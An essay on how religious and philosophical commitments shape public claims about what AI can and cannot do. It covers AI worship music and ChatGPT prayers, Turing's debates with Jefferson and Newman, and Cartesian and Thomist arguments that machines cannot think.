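# How religious and philosophical commitments shape public claims about the limits of AI

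## Kinds of belief and kinds of claim about machine limits

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things people need intelligence to do, such as translating a letter, proving a theorem or composing a song. Since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, people have argued publicly about the limits of such machines. Mathematicians, clergy, novelists and engineers have taken part, many of them with already settled views about what a human being is. A Christian may believe that God gives each person a soul, for example, while a neuroscientist may believe that a mind is simply what a brain does. These beliefs are examples of commitments. A commitment is a belief about what humans, minds or the world fundamentally are, which a person holds before any particular question about AI comes up.

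### Three families of commitment

Religious commitments relate humans to God or to some other reality beyond the physical world. For Jews and Christians, the central teaching is that God made humans in his own likeness, the "image of God", and so gave them a special standing. Many believers are also dualists, meaning that they take the mind or soul to be non-physical. Pope Leo XIV stated a religious commitment in his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, which the Vatican released in May as *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). The US Catholic bishops' conference reported in *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) that he described Christianity's most original contribution to the discussion as the conviction that humans always transcend "any possible technical simulation".

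Humanists value human experience, judgment and responsibility, and hold that calculation cannot supply them. Someone who thinks that only a person should sentence a criminal, because only a person can answer for the sentence, is reasoning as a humanist, whether or not they believe in God.

Materialists (or physicalists) hold that everything is physical, minds included, which leaves open whether machines could have minds. Functionalists think a mind is defined by what it does and how its parts interact, so a silicon system could have one. Biological naturalists think minds depend on the causal powers of living tissue, and they doubt a computer could have one however well it performs.

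The families overlap a good deal. Leo XIV is a humanist as well as a Catholic. John Searle, the philosopher who argued in 1980 that a program can shuffle symbols without understanding them, was a materialist sceptic because he took understanding to be a product of the brain's biology. People in one family also borrow arguments from another. In *AI Can Preach and Sing. So Why Can't It Worship God?* (2022), published in the American evangelical magazine Christianity Today, the theologian Simeon Xu took much of his case from two scientists whose arguments don't involve a soul. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden argued that minds need life and life needs metabolism, which a computer can model but cannot have. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio denied that organisms are algorithms.

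### Three kinds of claim

Take the sentence "no machine can write a real hymn". A speaker could mean three quite different things by it.

A claim that a machine will never do some task is a performance claim. Results can refute it if the speaker specifies the task. If the task is to write church music that listeners cannot tell from human work, machines did much of it years ago. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) notes that DeepBach, a program from 2017, produced chorales (settings of hymn tunes) in the style of Bach that were difficult to distinguish from the originals. The evidence is clearer if the task is to win an audience. In November 2025 a singer called Solomon Ray topped the iTunes chart of Christian and gospel albums, as Christianity Today reported in *The Current No. 1 Christian Artist Has No Soul* (2025). Christopher Townsend, a rapper from Mississippi, had made Ray's voice,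 persona and lyrics with AI. By December the songs had passed seven million streams, according to figures from the singer's Instagram account that Axios quoted in *Synthetic soul* (2025).

Some evidence points the other way. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) describes a blind test in which listeners heard one human song and one AI song. They did no better than guessing when the songs were paired at random, but they could pick out the AI song when the two were very similar. Solomon Ray, a worship leader in Montana who shares his name with an AI singer, told Christianity Today that he recognised the singer as AI at once from something in the high end of the vocals. But engineers can work on a flaw in the vocals, so it doesn't support a claim of "never". A sceptic could still predict that no machine will write a hymn that congregations keep singing for two centuries, a prediction nobody has tested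 yet.

The sentence may instead be an inner-life claim: the machine can produce the hymn, but it does not understand, feel or mean anything by it. John Piper, an influential American Baptist preacher, made such a claim at a conference in 2025, after reading aloud a thirty-second prayer he had asked ChatGPT to write in the theology of Don Carson, a biblical scholar. According to *John Piper Reads Prayer Written by AI* (2025), from the radio station AM 1380 The Answer, people in the hall said amen, and Piper then told them that this was not praise. Computers "do words better than you", he said, but "they don't feel anything". A better prayer from ChatGPT could not count against this claim, because Piper had already granted that the words were excellent. To settle it, people would have to argue about what feeling is and what it requires, and they would also have to say how strong the claim is.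 *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a scheme for sorting objections to digital minds, separates objections that conscious computers face serious practical obstacles from objections that they are impossible. Piper's claim is of the stronger sort, because he said in an interview for Desiring God, the ministry he founded, that no AI "will ever be able to worship".

The sentence may instead be a moral claim, that a machine should not write hymns or that a church should not sing them, whatever the machine can do. Christians made claims like this long before computers. Churches of Christ have historically objected to mechanical instruments in congregational singing, and the objection never depended on doubting that an organ can play the music. The Montana worship leader's complaint was also moral. He said that a person who has AI generate a song pours none of his heart into it,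 and that "God wants costly worship". Townsend, who is also a Christian, replied that God can use any vehicle to reach people. The dispute continues. In *Music-making* (Evangelicals Now, November 2026), David Shepherd described composing with AI and expected the admission alone to worry some fellow Christians.

People often treat these claims as one, but a person can hold any of them without the others. Write to Understand's *Should ChatGPT Write Your Prayers?*, a pastor's response to Piper, agrees that ChatGPT does not worship. But the people who come to the pastor ask whether they themselves are worshipping when they pray in ChatGPT's words, and the inner-life claim does not settle that by itself. Piper's moral rule does not rest on the inner-life claim either. He told Desiring God that pastors may use ChatGPT for information and inspiration, but that passing off its writing as one's own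 would be "wicked" because it deceives. The rule would apply equally to a human ghostwriter, and Piper said that ready-made sermon aids had appalled him all along.

### Four ways a commitment can shape a claim

A commitment can be a premise, a step without which the conclusion does not follow. One test is to remove the commitment and ask whether someone who does not share it could still accept the conclusion. Forrest Frank, a popular Christian singer, objected to Solomon Ray's music because AI "does not have the Holy Spirit inside of it", and thought it strange to open one's spirit to something that has no spirit. His objection depends entirely on belief in the Holy Spirit. Xu's argument depends on theology only in part. An atheist could accept Boden's point about metabolism and conclude that silicon machines are not conscious. But Xu also holds that the difference between human and machine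 worshippers is more than biological, because the Holy Spirit moves the human spirit in worship, and this claim requires his theology.

Commitments also shape claims about machine limits through definitions. Piper defines worship as "right feeling about God". If machines feel nothing, it follows that no machine worships, whatever it produces. The evidence suggests that he did not choose this definition to exclude machines. He took it from a passage in Matthew's gospel where Jesus condemns people who honour God with their lips while their hearts are far away, so it excludes insincere humans as firmly as it excludes ChatGPT. A definition is more likely to be rigged if the speaker cannot name anything a machine could do to qualify for a word like "creativity", or tightens the definition each time a machine meets it. Definitions can also favour machines. If "intelligence" just means giving right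 answers, a machine that is good enough at answering questions is intelligent.

Sometimes the reason for a definition is moral. Anatol Rapoport, reviewing a collection of early AI papers in 1964, believed people who denied that computers think had one defensible position left, a religious refusal of idolatry. Beth Singler and Fraser Watts quote his reasoning in their *Introduction* to a Cambridge Companion on religion and AI. If calling a computer's activity "thinking" gives it a claim on human sympathy, and people then have less sympathy for one another, there is a reason to withhold the word regardless of what the computer does.

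People who share a religious commitment can still disagree about what makes humans distinct. Piper's critics at American Reformer, a Protestant journal, argued in *AI Prayer* (2025) that feeling is the wrong basis for distinguishing humans from AI, or even from animals.

It is harder to show that a commitment is a motive, leading a person to look for objections or letting him ignore them. In 1980 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called Searle's paper a "religious diatribe against AI, masquerading as a serious scientific argument". He placed Searle among people with an "instinctive horror" of any explaining away of the soul, and acknowledged that he himself found "the ultimate religion" in reductionism. Hofstadter may have been right about Searle, but a single paper could hardly show it. The evidence would have to be a pattern of conduct over years, such as demanding stricter proof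 for unwelcome results than for welcome ones, or moving to the next objection with undiminished confidence when one fails.

Guesses about people's motives can also be wrong. Grego Peña-Camprubí, who studies American congregations, reports in Studying Congregations' *Where AI Meets the Holy Spirit* (2026) that theological objection was the rarest reason church leaders gave for not using AI, far behind environmental and ethical worries. Theological concerns came up mostly among the heaviest users, who would not use AI for sermons.

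Finally, audiences decide whom to trust partly by the speaker's commitments. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Singler and Watts describe widespread mockery among AI technologists, which seemed to grow as they learned about his religious life, including his ordination as a mystic Christian priest. One journalist dismissed him as "a guy who wants to believe in fairy tales". His ordination did not weaken his argument for sentience. But the mockery might have grown anyway, because the story was spreading at the same time. A proper test would present the same argument to two audiences and tell only one of them about the speaker's faith.

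Relying on cues can be reasonable. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an online essay, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. We cannot check its calculations, but we trust its moves because we know what sort of process produces them. Most people who hear an argument about machine consciousness cannot check it either, so the speaker's identity is part of the evidence they have.

### The genetic fallacy and its limit

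A critic who finds a religious or philosophical commitment behind a claim may think he has refuted the claim. Logicians call this mistake the genetic fallacy, which *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) defines as drawing a conclusion solely from origin. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis gave a version of it the comic name "Bulverism". In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, he says that one must show that a man is wrong before explaining how he came to be wrong.

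In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002), the philosopher Kevin Klement explains why the origin of a belief rarely shows that it is false. Whether the cat is on the mat does not depend on who believes it or why. A toy that gives random yes-or-no answers is right about half the time, so learning that someone got a belief from it shows only that the belief has no support. To infer that the belief is false, one would need to know that it came from a method that is wrong more often than right, and such methods are rare.

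Klement finds an exception when the argument is itself about where a belief comes from. Suppose someone argues that machines have no feelings because this best explains why nearly everybody senses that they have none. A critic who offers a better explanation, such as centuries of teaching about the soul, commits no fallacy, because he is disputing a premise. This removes one argument but does not show that machines feel.

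Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science, goes further in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021). Nazi Germany's early measures against smoking do not discredit smoking bans, because we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking kills. Where such evidence is missing, Boudry argues, a belief's origin matters a good deal to how far we should trust it. He concludes that religion's psychological origins count heavily against it, but this also assumes that there is no good independent evidence for God, which many believers would deny. His more modest point still seems right, though it affects the three kinds of claim unequally. The speaker's motive hardly matters for a performance claim, since anyone can run the test. Inner-life claims have no agreed test, so a known motive is a good reason to recheck the premises. With moral claims, the commitment is often already obvious,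 and the question is whether it is true and whether the conclusion follows.

Piper is a fair test case because he stated a motive. He told Desiring God that seeing that machines can simulate reasoning but not emotion frees people from being too afraid of AI, so his premise that machines cannot feel deserves a second look. His main support is that people find it ludicrous when a machine attempts to rejoice or grieve. This comes close to the kind of argument Klement describes, and a critic may fairly ask whether people laugh for some other reason. But Xu also denies that a machine can worship, partly by an argument from metabolism, which a critic who had dealt only with Piper's motives would still have to answer.

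## The first public debate in Britain, 1948 to 1952

In the summer of 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote *Intelligent Machinery*, a report on whether machines could behave intelligently, for the National Physical Laboratory in London, which had hired him after the war to design a computer. The report, collected in *The Essential Turing* (2004), begins with the reasons why people assumed, usually without argument, that machines could not. One was an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. Turing thought this was as common among intellectuals as among anyone else, since "they have more to lose". Another was a religious belief that trying to build such a machine was "a sort of Promethean irreverence", like the theft of fire from the gods.

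Turing called both reasons "purely emotional" and declined to refute them, though he thought that producing the machines would probably have some effect. The label seems fair for the dislike of rivals, which is a motive and gives no evidence either way. But the charge of irreverence is a moral claim with a premise about God, and in 1948 Turing offered no argument against it. Even so, the charge doesn't support the conclusion he was attacking, because a believer could think the machines irreverent and still expect them to work.

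Turing's other reasons were about machines. He dealt briefly with Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of logical systems. For the view that machines can only do simple, repetitive jobs, he quoted Dorothy Sayers, the detective novelist and Christian writer. In *The Mind of the Maker*, while mocking the idea that God made the universe and then left it to run by itself, she remarked that the nature of a machine is to do the same thing over and over. The setting is theological, but an atheist could have made the same remark. Turing treated it as a claim about what machines can do, and answered that electronic computers could already go through immense numbers of operations without repetition. For the machine he had designed, the number would have some sixty thousand digits.

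The last objection to machine intelligence was that any intelligence in a machine merely reflects its maker's. Turing compared this to giving a teacher the credit for a pupil's discoveries. The teacher would be pleased, but would not claim the results unless he had taught them to the pupil.

Turing did not think anyone could keep emotion entirely out of the question of machine intelligence, because the idea of intelligence was "itself emotional rather than mathematical". He wrote that whether we regard an object as intelligent depends partly on our own state of mind and training. A person who has found out the rules of its behaviour is less likely to think it intelligent, so two people could watch the same machine and disagree.

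### Jefferson's sonnet

The report stayed unpublished in Turing's lifetime, according to The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*, a page by his biographer Andrew Hodges. What newspaper readers met, in June 1949, was an attack on the idea. Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester University, where Turing now worked, gave the Lister Oration at the Royal College of Surgeons and called it "The Mind of Mechanical Man". He would not agree that machine equals brain until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. No mechanism, he said, could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. (Valves were the glass tubes that did the switching in early computers.)

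Jefferson's claim was about a machine's inner life, so a good machine sonnet would not have satisfied him. A reader cannot tell from the page whether a sonnet was written out of felt emotion. Jefferson also anticipated the obvious reply by adding that a machine might "artificially signal" a feeling, which he called an easy contrivance.

Jefferson also made a claim about how machines would behave. In *Can machines think?*, a history of the controversy, Gonçalves draws attention to Jefferson's remarks on the electromechanical tortoises of Grey Walter, a brain researcher who built small machines that moved about like animals. Jefferson granted that such a toy could look very lifelike, but he imagined that a real tortoise would soon find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate", because hormones and emotion shape what animals do. He was claiming that the machine's behaviour would give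 it away, which an experiment could in principle disprove.

Jefferson warned in the oration that the concept of thinking like machines lent itself to harmful political dogmas, and that it "erodes religious beliefs that have been mainstays of social conduct". But his argument about sonnets does not depend on those beliefs, and an atheist could accept everything he said about nerves, hormones and feeling. He valued religion for its effect on conduct and did not argue that it was true.

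The Times reported the oration on 10 June under the headline "No mind for mechanical man" and asked the Manchester laboratory for a reply. Turing's reply appeared the next day. He saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field that the human intellect normally covers and "eventually compete on equal terms". He did not think one could draw the line even at sonnets, though he called the comparison a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. He said that the university wanted to find out how far a machine could think for itself. Hodges points out that this was not the laboratory's official purpose, and that Turing's senior colleagues would not have said it. When the British Medical Journal printed the oration two weeks later, its editorial supposed that Turing had not meant his remark about sonnets too seriously.

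Turing had answered Jefferson's claim about sonnets and feeling with a claim about performance. Jefferson remembered the joke for years. In a 1960 postscript to *The mind of mechanical man*, he called his lecture "a protest against jumping to conclusions" and recalled Turing as believing that computers had all but solved the problem of mind and brain. Jefferson's recollection overstates Turing's confidence. In a 1951 BBC talk, Turing agreed with critics that nobody yet knew how to program a computer to behave like a brain, and said there was nothing yet worth putting before a jury.

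The argument continued in Manchester that autumn, at a philosophy department seminar on 27 October. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued from Gödel's theorem that people can solve problems machines cannot. Max Newman, the mathematician who had brought Turing to Manchester, answered that logic could not settle the question. According to the surviving notes, which Gonçalves quotes, he said that it must rest on "a belief that a machine cannot do anything radically new", and that people should work on this experimentally. Newman recognised his opponents' view as a commitment and proposed treating it as a hypothesis.

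### Turing's paper in *Mind*

In 1950 the philosophy journal *Mind* published Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing thought the question whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator, after five minutes, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly. He then set out and answered nine objections. Robin Gandy, Turing's friend and only doctoral student, called the paper propaganda and remembered him reading passages aloud with a smile, sometimes with a giggle.

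The first objection Turing (1950) considered was the theological one, that thinking is a function of man's immortal soul, that God has given such a soul to every man and woman but to no animal or machine, and that therefore no animal or machine can think. Turing named nobody who held this view. He wrote "I am unable to accept any part of this", but then attempted a reply in theological terms, which may be why some popular accounts wrongly report that he did not reject the argument.

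In his main reply to the theological objection, Turing granted for the sake of argument that only a soul can think, but disputed that only humans can have one. He accepted that God cannot make one equal to two, but argued that God is free to give an elephant a soul if He sees fit, and that we might expect Him to do so along with a mutation that gave the elephant a suitably improved brain. Turing applied the same argument to machines, so that anyone who insists no machine can think is restricting God's omnipotence. He thought people find the case of the machine harder to accept only because they consider it less likely that God would judge the circumstances suitable for giving it a soul.

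Turing's argument that an omnipotent God could give a machine a soul undermines the claim that no machine can think. A believer who accepts the argument may still say that God has given souls only to humans, and that no machine does think. This is consistent with omnipotence, because God need not have done everything he can do. The believer would then need some source, such as scripture or church teaching, for what God has done. Turing anticipated an appeal to scripture. He recalled that people in Galileo's time had quoted Joshua and the Psalms against the idea that the earth moves, and that the argument had looked much better before the astronomy was known. The comparison is weak evidence about souls, because astronomers had a way of finding out whether the earth moves and there is no comparable way of finding out what has a soul.

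Besides his main reply, Turing said he would find the objection more convincing if it classed animals with humans, since he thought living and lifeless things differed more than humans and other animals did. He also tried to make the orthodox view look arbitrary by asking what Christians thought of "the Moslem view that women have no souls". This comparison fails because Muslims hold no such view; Turing was repeating an old Western legend.

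In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing also answered the charge of irreverence that he had brushed aside in 1948. He wrote that people who build thinking machines would no more usurp God's power of creating souls than parents do in having children. Both would be instruments of His will, "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". This answers the moral objection, but only for a reader who believes in God.

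Turing dismissively called the next objection "heads in the sand". It holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot. He admitted that few people would say this so openly, but he thought it affected most who considered the matter, and he linked the popularity of the theological argument to the same wish for mankind to be superior. He gave no evidence for the link, but his case did not depend much on it, because he had already answered the theological argument on its merits and did not offer the wish as a refutation. He recommended consolation for those who felt the wish, and suggested they might look for it in the transmigration of souls.

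Turing suspected that people who held the theological or "heads in the sand" objections would not be interested in any criteria for deciding whether machines can think. If he was right, the theological objection implies nothing about how well a machine could do in the imitation game. A machine could win every round, and people who held the objection would still say it was not thinking.

### The argument from consciousness

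Turing quoted at length Jefferson's demand that a machine write a sonnet from emotions it felt, and called this the argument from consciousness. In its most extreme form, he said, one can be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine and feeling oneself think. By the same reasoning, one can be sure that another person thinks only by being that person. This is solipsism, the position that one can be certain only of one's own mind. Since nobody can live or talk on that basis, we keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing was sure that Jefferson was no solipsist and expected him to accept the imitation game as a test instead.

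To make his test attractive, Turing invented an oral examination on a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the opening line, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner says that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, the machine objects that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing did not believe that Jefferson would call sustained answers like these "an easy contrivance". The example suited Jefferson's lecture, which had discussed Descartes's suggestion that conversation would expose a machine. Gonçalves describes heavy pencil marks in Turing's copy beside that passage and the one about the sonnet.

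Turing's argument left Jefferson a reply, because we don't have to choose between solipsism and judging by conversation alone. We know that other people have bodies and brains like ours, and that is a reason to think they feel as we do, apart from anything they say. A computer gives us no such reason. This reply would have suited Jefferson, a surgeon who had just lectured on nerves and hormones, and it doesn't require belief in a soul. Turing's argument is strong against anyone who demands certainty about other minds, but much weaker against someone who only wants the kind of evidence we have about each other. Turing accepted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but said that people need not solve it before answering his question.

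Turing suspected that many complaints about machines were disguised forms of the argument from consciousness. People grant that a machine can do many things, he wrote, but say that it will never do X, where X may be to fall in love, tell right from wrong, learn from experience or enjoy strawberries and cream. These sound like claims about performance, yet if one describes a method by which a machine could do X, critics tend to find the method "rather base" and are not impressed. Where the doubt was sincere, Turing attributed it to induction. People had seen thousands of machines, all ugly and good for one purpose, and had concluded that machines must be like that. They could reach this conclusion from limited experience of machines, without any belief about the soul.

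### Lovelace's remark

The oldest objection in the debate dates from 1843, when Ada Lovelace published an English translation of an Italian engineer's article on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not finished building. People mainly remember her own comments, the *Notes by the Translator*. In a passage that Libarynth's *the analytical engine* reprints, she wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. She added that it could follow analysis but could not anticipate any analytical truths.

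Lovelace gave no religious reason for this. She was describing one machine, and a blog post, *ada lovelace and first computer program* (2018), quotes her suggestion that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in suitable form. Later readers turned her remark into a performance claim about all computers. Turing found the remark in a 1949 book by the Cambridge physicist Douglas Hartree, who had been protesting since 1946 against the phrase "electronic brain". Hartree held that the designer and the operator did all the thinking beforehand. He also had a humanist commitment, and the Daily Telegraph reported him in 1946 as saying that the fashion for decrying human reason was "a path which leads straight to Nazism". His technical point does not depend on that commitment, and he did not treat the limit as permanent. In the 1949 book he called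 it a "stimulating and exciting question" whether one could build equipment that learns.

Turing agreed with Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence that machines could do more than they were instructed to do. He answered the complaint that a machine never does anything really new by asking who could be certain that his own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching. Others complained that a machine never takes us by surprise, but Turing said that machines often surprised him. He thought this complaint came partly from a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

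Turing foresaw the reply that machines surprised him only because his own calculations were slapdash. He answered it better in his 1951 radio talk, where he pointed out that people slide from "the machine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform" to "it can *only* do" what we know how to order. He granted that a machine does only what we order, since anything else is a fault. But we may give orders without knowing what will result, just as we can plant a seed without understanding germination. If a program then did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated something. A critic can still reserve the word "originate" for deliberate creation, but she can't conclude that a machine's results will be stale just because it follows orders.

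### On the radio

The 1951 talk also contains the clearest statement of Turing's own commitment. He said that if we accept that real brains are "a sort of machine", it follows that a suitably programmed digital computer will behave like a brain. He added that the brain's behaviour must be predictable by calculation, at least in principle, and mentioned that the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied this on grounds of quantum mechanics. Turing's argument rests on a materialist view of the brain, which he acknowledged one could "quite reasonably" challenge. He also said that free will may be an illusion, or it may be real but leave no trace in behaviour, in which case even a perfect imitation would be "a mere sham". He did not know how anyone could decide between the two.

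In January 1952 the BBC broadcast a discussion between Turing, Jefferson, Newman and Richard Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher who chaired it. No recording survives, but the script does. None of the four appealed to the idea of a soul. The Bible came up only once, when Newman was explaining why a program written specially to print "I don't like your programme" would prove nothing. He recalled that as a boy he had thought it unfair that people in the Bible did things so that a prophecy might come true.

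Jefferson wanted a machine to reject a problem because the problem offended it in some way. This was still a claim about inner life, but he based it on the body. He said that worries, appetites, sex and fatigue run through human thought, and that machines "have no genes, no pedigrees". His stated premise was that man is "essentially a chemical machine". That is hard to reconcile with an immaterial mind, and his view is closer to biological naturalism. By the end he was willing to call a computer's results "thought", but he denied that the computer copied any part of a brain. He still believed the ideas came from "that old slow coach, man".

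Turing confined himself to performance. He proposed that a jury question hidden machines, and that those which fooled a considerable proportion of jurors be called "Grade A", a label meant to avoid prejudging whether they think. He expected this to take at least a hundred years if no questions were barred. When Newman objected that some calculations would take thousands of millions of years, Turing replied that brains manage such things in reasonable time, so the difficulty may be smaller than it looks. This reply relied on his premise from 1951 without stating it, and gave no reassurance to a listener who thought that the mind is more than the brain.

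Newman was the most cautious about machines and said the least about what minds are. He compared a computer's work to the mosaics at Ravenna, which binoculars show to be little coloured stones with cement in between. He did not think it obvious where the limit lay on the patterns of thought that such simple parts could imitate. His doubts were about computing time. He thought it most unlikely that engineers could ever make computers more than a thousand or two times faster, but they did so within a few decades. As a test, he suggested that a machine would have begun to think when it could find new methods for mathematical problems, pouncing on a promising idea as a mathematician does.

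Braithwaite based his claims on psychology. He argued that people can learn from all kinds of experience because their appetites decide what they attend to, so a machine would need something like appetites to learn as widely. He also doubted that a machine could notice a vague likeness between two cases if its program didn't specify what sort of likeness to look for. Both claims are about what machines can do, and neither rests on a belief about what a human being ultimately is. Braithwaite set aside whether a machine could feel because he considered it irrelevant to whether it could think, a view Jefferson rejected.

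In a letter to a friend, reproduced in *Yours in distress* (2014), Turing wrote that he found Jefferson "rather disappointing" in the broadcast. He also said he would shortly plead guilty to a charge of sexual offences with a young man. Homosexual acts were then a crime in Britain. He feared that some people might in future use a syllogism: Turing believes machines think, Turing lies with men, therefore machines do not think.

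## The religious case that machines cannot think

The theological objection that Turing answered in 1950 came without supporting reasons. Religious philosophers who denied that machines could think did give reasons, most of which do not depend on scripture. These come from two accounts of the soul, one by René Descartes and an older one by Thomas Aquinas, that lead to quite different predictions about machines.

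### Descartes's two tests

In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes argued that an animal's body is a kind of machine. He thought that if someone built a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey, we would have no way of telling it from a real monkey. But he thought we could tell a machine in the shape of a human being from a real person in two ways.

Descartes's first test was language. He allowed that a machine might utter words, and even cry out that it was hurt when someone touched it in a certain place, but he held that it could never arrange words in different ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest human being can. His second test was general competence. A machine might do some things better than any of us, as a clock keeps time better than we do, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of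 its parts, not from knowledge.

Descartes based both predictions on the same argument. Reason, he wrote, is a "universal instrument" that serves in any situation, while a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. He thought it impossible, for practical purposes, for a machine to have enough arrangements to cope with every situation in life. He concluded that the rational soul cannot come from matter and that God must create it specially.

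These are claims about what machines can do, and Descartes used them as evidence for a soul. The premise about organs turned out to be wrong. In 1936 Turing described a universal machine, which can carry out any procedure that any computing machine can if given the instructions as data. It doesn't need a new part for each task. Chatbots now answer sensibly on almost any subject, so machines have passed the first test as Descartes worded it. The second is harder to judge because he didn't list the actions a machine would have to perform. A follower of Descartes could respond by crediting chatbots with reason, or could keep believing in the soul but give up his argument for it, by saying that sensible conversation never proved a soul was present.

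### Aquinas and the grasp of truth

Catholic teachers have drawn on the philosophy of Aquinas, a thirteenth-century Dominican friar, more than on almost anyone else's. He took from Aristotle the view, called hylomorphism, that soul and body form one being. The soul is the body's form, which makes its matter a living human being and not a corpse. Plants and animals also have souls in this sense, because a soul is whatever makes a living thing alive. So Aquinas's followers, called Thomists, don't picture the body as a machine with a mind added to it. When they consider a computer, they first ask whether it is alive.

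Aquinas thought that seeing, remembering and imagining were acts of bodily organs, which animals also perform, and that only the intellect sets humans apart. Two Vatican departments revived his account of the intellect in January 2025 in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. The note describes *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, and *ratio*, step-by-step reasoning towards a judgement, as two ways in which one intelligence works. *Intellectus* comes first because reasoning depends on it.

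A student who checks a proof line by line is using *ratio*. When she sees why the result has to be true, she is using *intellectus*. But she also needs *intellectus* at every line, to see that it follows from the one before. A Thomist therefore wouldn't say that a computer does even the *ratio* half of thinking, because a sequence of symbols is not reasoning unless someone sees that each step follows.

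The argument that machines cannot think can be set out in seven steps. The second and third draw most on the American philosopher James Ross, who published his version in 1992.

1. To think is to grasp what something is in general, and to reason from that. Someone who understands triangles has understood a nature that every triangle shares, including those she has never seen.
2. A thought of this kind has a definite content. When a person adds two numbers she is adding, and not doing something that merely resembles addition.
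3. No physical process has a definite content by itself. A calculator gives a finite number of answers before it wears out. Those answers fit addition, but they also fit countless other rules that agree with addition up to that point and then depart from it.
4. So thinking is not wholly a physical process.
5. People do think, so something in them is not physical. This is the intellect, a power of the human soul.
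6. A machine is an arrangement of physical parts, and nobody can produce an intellect by arranging parts. What its symbols mean depends on the people who make and use it.
7. So no machine thinks, however good its answers are.

The conclusion is a claim about the machine's inner life. A Thomist can accept any test result, because the third step of the argument already grants that all the machine's answers may be right. A chatbot that would have astonished Descartes therefore gives her no reason to change her mind.

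Turing's imaginary opponent had no answer to the question of why God could not give a machine a soul, but the sixth step supplies one. Thomists hold that an artefact, such as a chair or a computer, has only the arrangement that people have imposed on its materials, while a soul is the form of a living body. If God gave an intellect to the matter of a computer, the result would be a new living thing, not a machine. This answer is consistent with omnipotence, but it does not help anyone who wants to know whether the thing in the laboratory might be thinking, whether or not it should be called a machine.

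None of the steps depends on revelation. Aristotle, who was not a Christian, argued that the intellect has no bodily organ, and an atheist could accept everything down to the fourth step. The first step defines thinking more strictly than people ordinarily do, but Aquinas can't have chosen that definition to exclude computers, since he used it to separate humans from animals some seven centuries before anyone built a computer. The argument uses almost no facts about machines except that people assemble them from parts, and it depends almost entirely on the third step.

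Stanley Jaki, a Hungarian-born Benedictine priest and historian of physics, reached the same conclusion with a different argument in *Brain, Mind and Computers* (1969). He drew on the history of computing, brain research and psychology, and on Gödel's theorem, to argue that scientists who called the mind a machine had never shown that it was one. His historical argument can support only a weaker conclusion than the seven steps can, because a claim that nobody has yet proved may still be true.

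### The functionalist reply

Functionalists, who define a mind by what it does and how its parts interact, will dispute the third step. A brain is also physical and gives a finite number of answers before it stops working, so if a calculator's record leaves open whether it was adding, a person's does too. They say instead that a system's organisation determines what it is doing, including what counts as a mistake. When an old calculator starts giving wrong sums, we say that it is broken, not that it was following some other rule all along.

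Thomists accept the comparison with the brain and think it supports their view. If the brain alone doesn't settle what a person is thinking, they argue, then thinking involves more than the brain. Ross also argued that nobody can avoid his argument by denying that people really add or reason. If people never reason validly, and only do something close to it, then the functionalist's reply, which she presents as a valid argument, isn't valid either. Calling the calculator "broken" means that it fails at a purpose its makers gave it.

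The functionalist's best response is to point to purposes that nobody intended. A heart can fail at pumping, but on Darwin's account it got that purpose from natural selection, not from a designer. Training might likewise give AI systems purposes. Pope Leo XIV himself describes current systems as "cultivated" more than "built", since developers set up a framework and do not design every detail. If selection or training can give a physical process a purpose of its own, the third step is false.

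A Thomist can answer that a history of selection is also finite, and fits as many rules as the calculator's answers do. This is a serious difficulty, and nonreligious philosophers have struggled with it too, arguing, for example, about whether a frog's eye signals flies or only small dark things that move. But the third step of the Thomist's argument is that no physical account of meaning can ever succeed, and the failure of the accounts offered so far is weak evidence for that.

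Functionalists can also ask what *intellectus* does. If it makes people better at solving problems, machines that lack it should fail somewhere, and people can look for the failures. If it makes no observable difference, it is hard to see how anyone knows that other people have it. Thomists answer that they do not infer it from performance. A sleeping adult or a newborn baby has an intellect because each is human, whether or not it is in use. Jefferson could similarly reply that we share a kind of body with other people and not with computers. The Thomist position is consistent, but it means that nothing a machine does can count as evidence for or against it.

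### Two Vatican documents

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* begins its argument by distinguishing two senses of "intelligence". In human beings, intelligence is a faculty of the whole person. In AI, the sense is functional, and engineers judge a system by whether it produces the right responses, regardless of how. Its example is the Turing test, which covers only the performance of particular intellectual tasks and leaves out abstraction, emotion, creativity and moral and religious sensibility. It concludes that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think".

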